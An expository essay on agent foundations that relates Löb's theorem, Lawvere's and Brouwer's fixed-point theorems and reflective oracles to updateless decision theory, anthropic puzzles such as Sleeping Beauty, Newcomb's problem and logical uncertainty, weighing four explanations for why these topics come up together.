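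Ikeda (2026), in *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories*, identifies a general structure sufficient for Löb's theorem. The paper builds on a 2023 dissertation by Sridhar Ramesh and studies systems that contain a version of themselves, as PA contains a description of PA's proofs. Applying a generalized diagonal lemma twice in such a system proves Löb's theorem. The framework also covers the levels used to evaluate modal agents and a form of recursion in programming, where □A means roughly that a value of type A will be available one step later. Löb's theorem therefore applies beyond arithmetic, but unlike Lawvere's theorem, it requires a system to represent its own reasoning.

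### Can one theorem cover both clusters?

In a 2017 post, Garrabrant asks whether Brouwer's theorem could also follow from Lawvere's. Agents label both the rows and the columns of the table, and each entry is the probability that one agent takes a certain action after observing another. Garrabrant asks for a space of agents in which every continuous policy belongs to some agent and similar agents have similar policies. Given such a space, Lawvere's argument would show that every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, which is Brouwer's theorem in one dimension.

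If agents could not randomize, the function that swaps the two actions would rule this out. A circle of possible outputs would fail too, because a rotation moves every point. Every continuous function from the interval to itself does have a fixed point, but Sam Eisenstat showed that agents and policies still cannot match one to one continuously in both directions. If they did, Lawvere's construction would choose a fixed point for each function in a way that varies continuously with the function. The function that adds t to a number and cuts off the result at 0 and 1 shows why this is impossible. Its only fixed point is 1 when t is slightly positive and 0 when t is slightly negative, so a tiny change in the function moves the fixed point across the whole interval.

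This leaves open whether several agents could share a policy. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*, argues that the original request is still impossible for spaces where the set of policies has a suitable topology. McCallum's reason is that Lawvere's proof constructs its fixed point, while Brouwer's theorem has no constructive proof. McCallum does derive Brouwer's theorem from a modified version of Lawvere's, in which the same set of agents has two topologies, one for rows and one for columns.

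*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Eisenstat, 2017) answers a version of the question that replaces continuity with computability. The labels are programs that can call a reflective oracle, and the entry E(i, n) is the probability that program i outputs 1 on input n. The oracle fills in the missing probabilities of programs that may not halt, so every entry in the table is defined, and every function to [0, 1] that can be computed with the oracle appears as a row. If g(y) = 1 − y, the diagonal argument gives the contrary program again, with an entry equal to 1 minus itself, which is 1/2. The same argument for other continuous functions g, in any finite number of dimensions, gives Brouwer's theorem.

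As Eisenstat points out, the proof is circular, because the oracle's existence depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. The result shows that a reflective oracle has the structure a diagonal argument needs, but the oracle's existence is still proved by topology, so the two clusters are connected here but remain separate.

### Three candidates for the common phenomenon

Löb's theorem is the narrowest candidate and explains the most about the cases it covers. Given a program's rule, the theorem can settle what the program does, even when most people guess wrong. It also identifies exactly which instances of trust a parent cannot prove. But it accounts for only the first four rows of the table, and it does not explain all cooperation, since two grounded FairBots cooperate without proving anything.

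Every row uses diagonalization. In the parent's case it appears only inside the proof of Löb's theorem, but in the others it also lets a sentence or program refer to itself. Diagonalization provides an equation but no information about the solution. The same lemma yields the Henkin, Gödel and liar sentences, with three different outcomes. We need further facts about proofs, probabilities or oracles to find out what happens to an agent.

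The broadest candidate, fixed points in general, also covers the solutions themselves, such as the assignment P, the inductor's prices and the Nash equilibria of ordinary games. But this category excludes very little, because almost any numerical equation describes a fixed point. A number solves h(x) = 0 exactly when it is a fixed point of x + h(x). The explanation therefore has to come from a particular theorem and its conditions. Yanofsky notes that many fixed-point theorems do not fit the diagonal scheme, and leaves open how to characterize the self-referential ones.

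None of the three candidates explains why an agent with a logical inductor can keep taking the $5, because that failure comes from never testing the $10.

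## Why decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty come up together

Researchers who start on decision theory often end up working on anthropic reasoning and logical uncertainty too. Anthropic reasoning concerns what to conclude from one's own existence, or which of several similar observers one is. Neither anthropic reasoning nor logical uncertainty is obviously about how to choose, and they have no obvious connection to each other. If Löb's theorem or diagonalization accounted for this overlap, the shared mathematics would explain much more than a few puzzles about proofs.

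### The overlap in Wei Dai's work

Dai wrote in *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2009) that anthropic puzzles first prompted updateless decision theory (UDT). In one of these puzzles, Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher, physicists think two theories, T1 and T2, are equally likely, and T2 implies a trillion times as many observers as T1. They plan a simple experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because our existence already favours T2 by a trillion to one. This argument uses the self-indication assumption, which treats one's existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

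Dai turns the puzzle into a decision. The experiment costs $1. If people skip it, they will build a power plant based on T2, which will explode and kill someone if T1 is true. A UDT agent does not update on its own existence, so it keeps both theories at 50%. But it counts the effects of its choice wherever its algorithm runs. For every death it causes in a T1 world, skipping the experiment saves $1 a trillion times in a T2 world. An agent that adds up these savings may skip the experiment, as the philosopher advises. An agent that cares about the average per person counts a saving of only $1 and runs it. Dai concludes that UDT converts anthropic problems into ethical ones.

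The same theory also needs to handle logical uncertainty. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the agent has to work out how the output of its source code S would affect every program that contains S, and programs with different code that always give the same output. It usually cannot calculate all of this, so Dai assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply probabilities, and calls the handling of such uncertainty an open problem.

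In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes moving from probability puzzles about copying and forgetting to decision theory, as a possible source of probability, and finally to the nature of philosophy itself. Dai estimates that each step left behind 90% to 99% of the people who had shared the previous interest. If most people who work on one of these subjects never reach the next, the subjects may come up together more because a small group of researchers is interested in all of them than because they are related.

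### Four explanations

The formal explanation extends LaVictoire's view of Löb's theorem as the self-reference of an algorithm that treats its own output as part of the universe. MIRI's *New report*, which announced LaVictoire's lecture notes in 2015, applies this view to research on self-modifying agents, not to anthropics. If this extension is right, the puzzles should disappear, or at least change, when the agent cannot prove anything about itself.

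Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) suggests that decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty call for the same skill. It describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. Philosophy may work on any problem, but it is very slow, so people use it to find faster methods for whole classes of problems. For example, they look for a decision theory instead of working through each decision philosophically. On this view, the three subjects come up together because none has an established method, and people who are good at one are drawn to the others. The same people should then also be drawn to ethics, where self-reference plays little part.

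This explanation also predicts that formal ability is not enough. Dai's example in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) is a machine that maximizes expected utility, starting from a fixed prior and updating it by Bayes' rule. The machine could be highly intelligent and still never realize that its prior was wrong or that updating was sometimes a mistake, though people have come to suspect both. A commenter on Dai's 2023 post objected that metaphilosophy is such a broad category that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it. If so, the explanation predicts an overlap between all confusing subjects, not just these three.

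*My take on agent foundations* (2018) combines the formal explanation with the idea of a shared skill. It interprets the field as an attempt to formalize "metaphilosophical competence", and gives the definition of a logical inductor as an example, because that definition states exactly what it means for a reasoner not to stay stuck in an error forever. Dai replied that MIRI could solve every open problem on its agenda and still be unable to build an AI that was good at philosophy. Dai sees a theory of logical uncertainty as a product of philosophical skill, but doesn't think having the theory gives anyone that skill.

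Demski and Garrabrant's work suggests that the three topics share a setting, the embedded agent. The standard models they criticize usually assume that the agent decides in one place, affects the world only through its actions and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An embedded agent may have copies, which lead to anthropic puzzles. Other agents may predict it, which leads to puzzles in decision theory. It also cannot compute everything, which leads to logical uncertainty. Restoring one of the standard assumptions should therefore remove the corresponding puzzle.

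The last explanation is that these subjects come up together because researchers chose proof-based tools. LaVictoire compared starting with formal systems, where theorems are easiest to prove, to searching first under the streetlight. If so, people with other tools would study the same subjects without mentioning Löb's theorem, and the theorem would become less prominent as tools changed. It did become less prominent when researchers turned to logical inductors and reflective oracles. But the choice of tools cannot explain how the overlap began, because Dai's 2009 agent does not search for proofs and the proof-based versions of UDT came later.

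### What remains without the proofs

We can test the formal explanation by considering agents that reason with probabilities instead of proving things about themselves. The Löbian obstacle does not arise for these agents. If the other puzzles have the same source, they should become easier too.

**Sleeping Beauty.** Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to heads?

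"Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and Beauty knew she would wake up however it landed. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment is repeated many times, only a third of the awakenings follow heads. Neither argument involves proofs, so the disagreement would remain without them.

Betting does not settle the matter either. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can pay c dollars for a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If she always buys, she gains 2(1 − c) after tails and loses c after heads, so she breaks even when c is 2/3, the thirders' probability for tails. If only one ticket per experiment counts, she breaks even at 1/2, as halfers would expect. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) suggests that until Beauty learns which day it is, she can act as if it were both. UDT then determines how she should bet once we specify how the winnings add up, but not what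 probability she should assign. A commenter on Dai's anthropics post complained that the theory leaves such questions to an unspecified "preference". In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai lists the origin of these preferences as an open problem.

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, an agent can take two boxes or only the second. The first box holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expects the agent to leave the first box behind.

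The predictor can be a psychologist who is right 90% of the time, and the agent can be a person who has never seen a formal proof. People who take only the second box get $900,000 on average, and those who take both get $101,000. Yet the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always adds $1,000 to the agent's payout. This conflict remains even if the predictor barely beats chance, because taking only the second box has the higher average whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%.

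In counterfactual mugging, an imaginary perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $100 after heads.

Before the coin flip, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin lands heads, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. The question is whether to follow the policy one would have chosen before the flip, and the answer does not depend on proofs.

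The problem also arises without Omega. MIRI's web edition of Demski and Garrabrant's chapter on decision theory gives an equivalent card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will conclude that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, p is always 1/2 and she loses 25 cents each time. As long as Bob has a good idea of her habits, Alice therefore does better to hide a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents in that round.

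Suppose nobody has calculated a certain binary digit of π because it is so far out. It seems sensible to give a probability of 1/2 to the digit being 1, but a coherent reasoner has to give either 0 or 1.

This puzzle is the clearest case against the formal explanation, because it doesn't involve the agent and so there are no proofs about the agent to remove. Logical inductors, a proposed solution, do involve self-reference, but the puzzle itself does not.

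The subjects also come up together in a problem where the agent proves nothing about itself. In the comments on Dai's anthropics post, participants discussed a counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks for $100. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been 0. Suppose the agent can calculate the digit before it answers. Dai argued at first that it should do so, and should refuse if the digit is 0, because if the digit is 1, the agent that Omega simulates will calculate this too and still agree to pay. Another participant replied that even when the digit is 1, Omega works out what the agent would do if it were 0, so an agent that would refuse in that case never gets the $10,000. On this reading, Omega and the agent both have to reason about a mathematically impossible situation,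 as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does when it considers the action it will not take.

### Copies and predictors as self-reference

Defenders of the formal explanation can reasonably reply that proofs are only one way for an agent to reason about itself. It also does so when it reasons about a copy, which runs the same algorithm elsewhere, or a predictor, which contains a model of that algorithm. Dai's 2009 formulation makes this explicit by writing the world as a program that calls the agent's algorithm S.

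| Puzzle | Where the world program uses S |
|---|---|
| Presumptuous philosopher | about a trillion times as often under T2 as under T1 |
| Sleeping Beauty | once after heads, twice after tails |
| Newcomb's problem | once to predict the choice and once to make it |
| Counterfactual mugging | after heads to make the choice, after tails to predict it |
| Distant digit of π | nowhere |

An agent that reasons about such a program is reasoning about itself. Demski and colleagues point out that the definition of UDT is circular, because it defines the agent's policy as the one with the highest expected utility given that it is the agent's policy. A quine resolves the circularity. This uses diagonalization, but not a provability predicate or Löb's theorem.

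Predictors also give rise to fixed points like those in self-referential sentences. Suppose a predictor announces which of two paths the agent will take, and the agent has a rule for responding to each announcement. An announcement is correct only if it is a fixed point of the rule, meaning that the agent responds by taking the announced path. If the rule is to do the opposite, like the chicken rule, no announcement can be correct. If the agent always does as announced, both announcements are correct, and the predictor can control the agent by choosing between them, as MIRI's edition of the chapter notes. The agent can protect itself by choosing its rule in advance.

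But the reply makes the formal explanation much less precise. Löb's theorem settles what happens when two FairBots meet, while listing where the world program calls S does not settle any of these puzzles. Halfers and thirders agree that Beauty wakes twice after tails, but disagree about what probability she should give heads when she wakes. In Newcomb's problem, the second call is a reason to take one box only if the agent should choose as though it controlled both calls, which causal decision theorists deny.

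The reply also relies on too broad a notion of self-reference, since a payroll program can call the same sorting routine twice without referring to itself. The calls to S are special because S reasons about the program that contains it, but one can argue for 1/2 or 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty without assuming that Beauty reasons this way.

The digit of π remains an exception. If uncertainty about it counts as self-referential because the agent is unsure what its own calculation would output, then so does uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, because the agent is unsure what it will see tomorrow, and so does nearly every other belief. If the digit doesn't count, the reply covers only cases with copies and predictors. An agent encounters these because it is part of the world, so the reply ends up close to Demski and Garrabrant's explanation.

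### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

A theorem about self-reference would support the formal explanation if it settled one of these puzzles without extra assumptions about what the agent controls or how copies count. Slepnev's proof-searching agent provably takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but this result relies on such an assumption, because Slepnev designed the agent to judge an action by everything that follows from it logically, including the prediction. Someone who thinks that only physical effects matter could accept the proof and still reject the design.

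One can test the shared setting by restoring the standard assumptions one at a time. If an agent has limited computing power but no copies or predictors, only logical uncertainty should remain, as it does when mathematicians estimate how likely a conjecture is to be true without thinking about anthropics or Newcomb's problem. The subjects should come up together again when the agent's copies or predictors depend on mathematics that it has not worked out, as they do in the mugging with a digit of π. But an agent outside the world with a slow computer would be just as unsure about the digit. The uncertainty there comes from the limit on computation, and being part of the world is only the usual reason for having that limit.

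The idea of a shared skill could be tested by giving researchers problems in decision theory, anthropics and logical uncertainty, along with problems in ethics and pure mathematics. It would support Dai's view if, among researchers of equal mathematical ability, those who did better on the first three subjects also did better in ethics. Scoring the answers would be difficult because most philosophical questions have no agreed answer. A historical study could instead use questions that were once confusing but now have accepted solutions, and check whether the people who made progress on one also made progress on others.

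The best way to test whether these topics come up together because of the choice of tools is to look at other research communities. Game theorists came across a version of Sleeping Beauty in the 1990s while studying players who forget their earlier moves, and they did not need Löb's theorem. This suggests that anthropics and decision theory are connected whatever tools one uses.

The connection with logical uncertainty is less secure, because it may come from modeling agents as programs rather than from choice itself. UDT describes an agent by its source code, which makes the agent's choice a mathematical fact and uncertainty about that choice logical uncertainty. People cannot read their own source code, and Dai lists how they should reason about correlations between their decisions and other people's as another open problem. The source of the connection depends on whether a theory that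 describes people by their habits and character would also need logical uncertainty.
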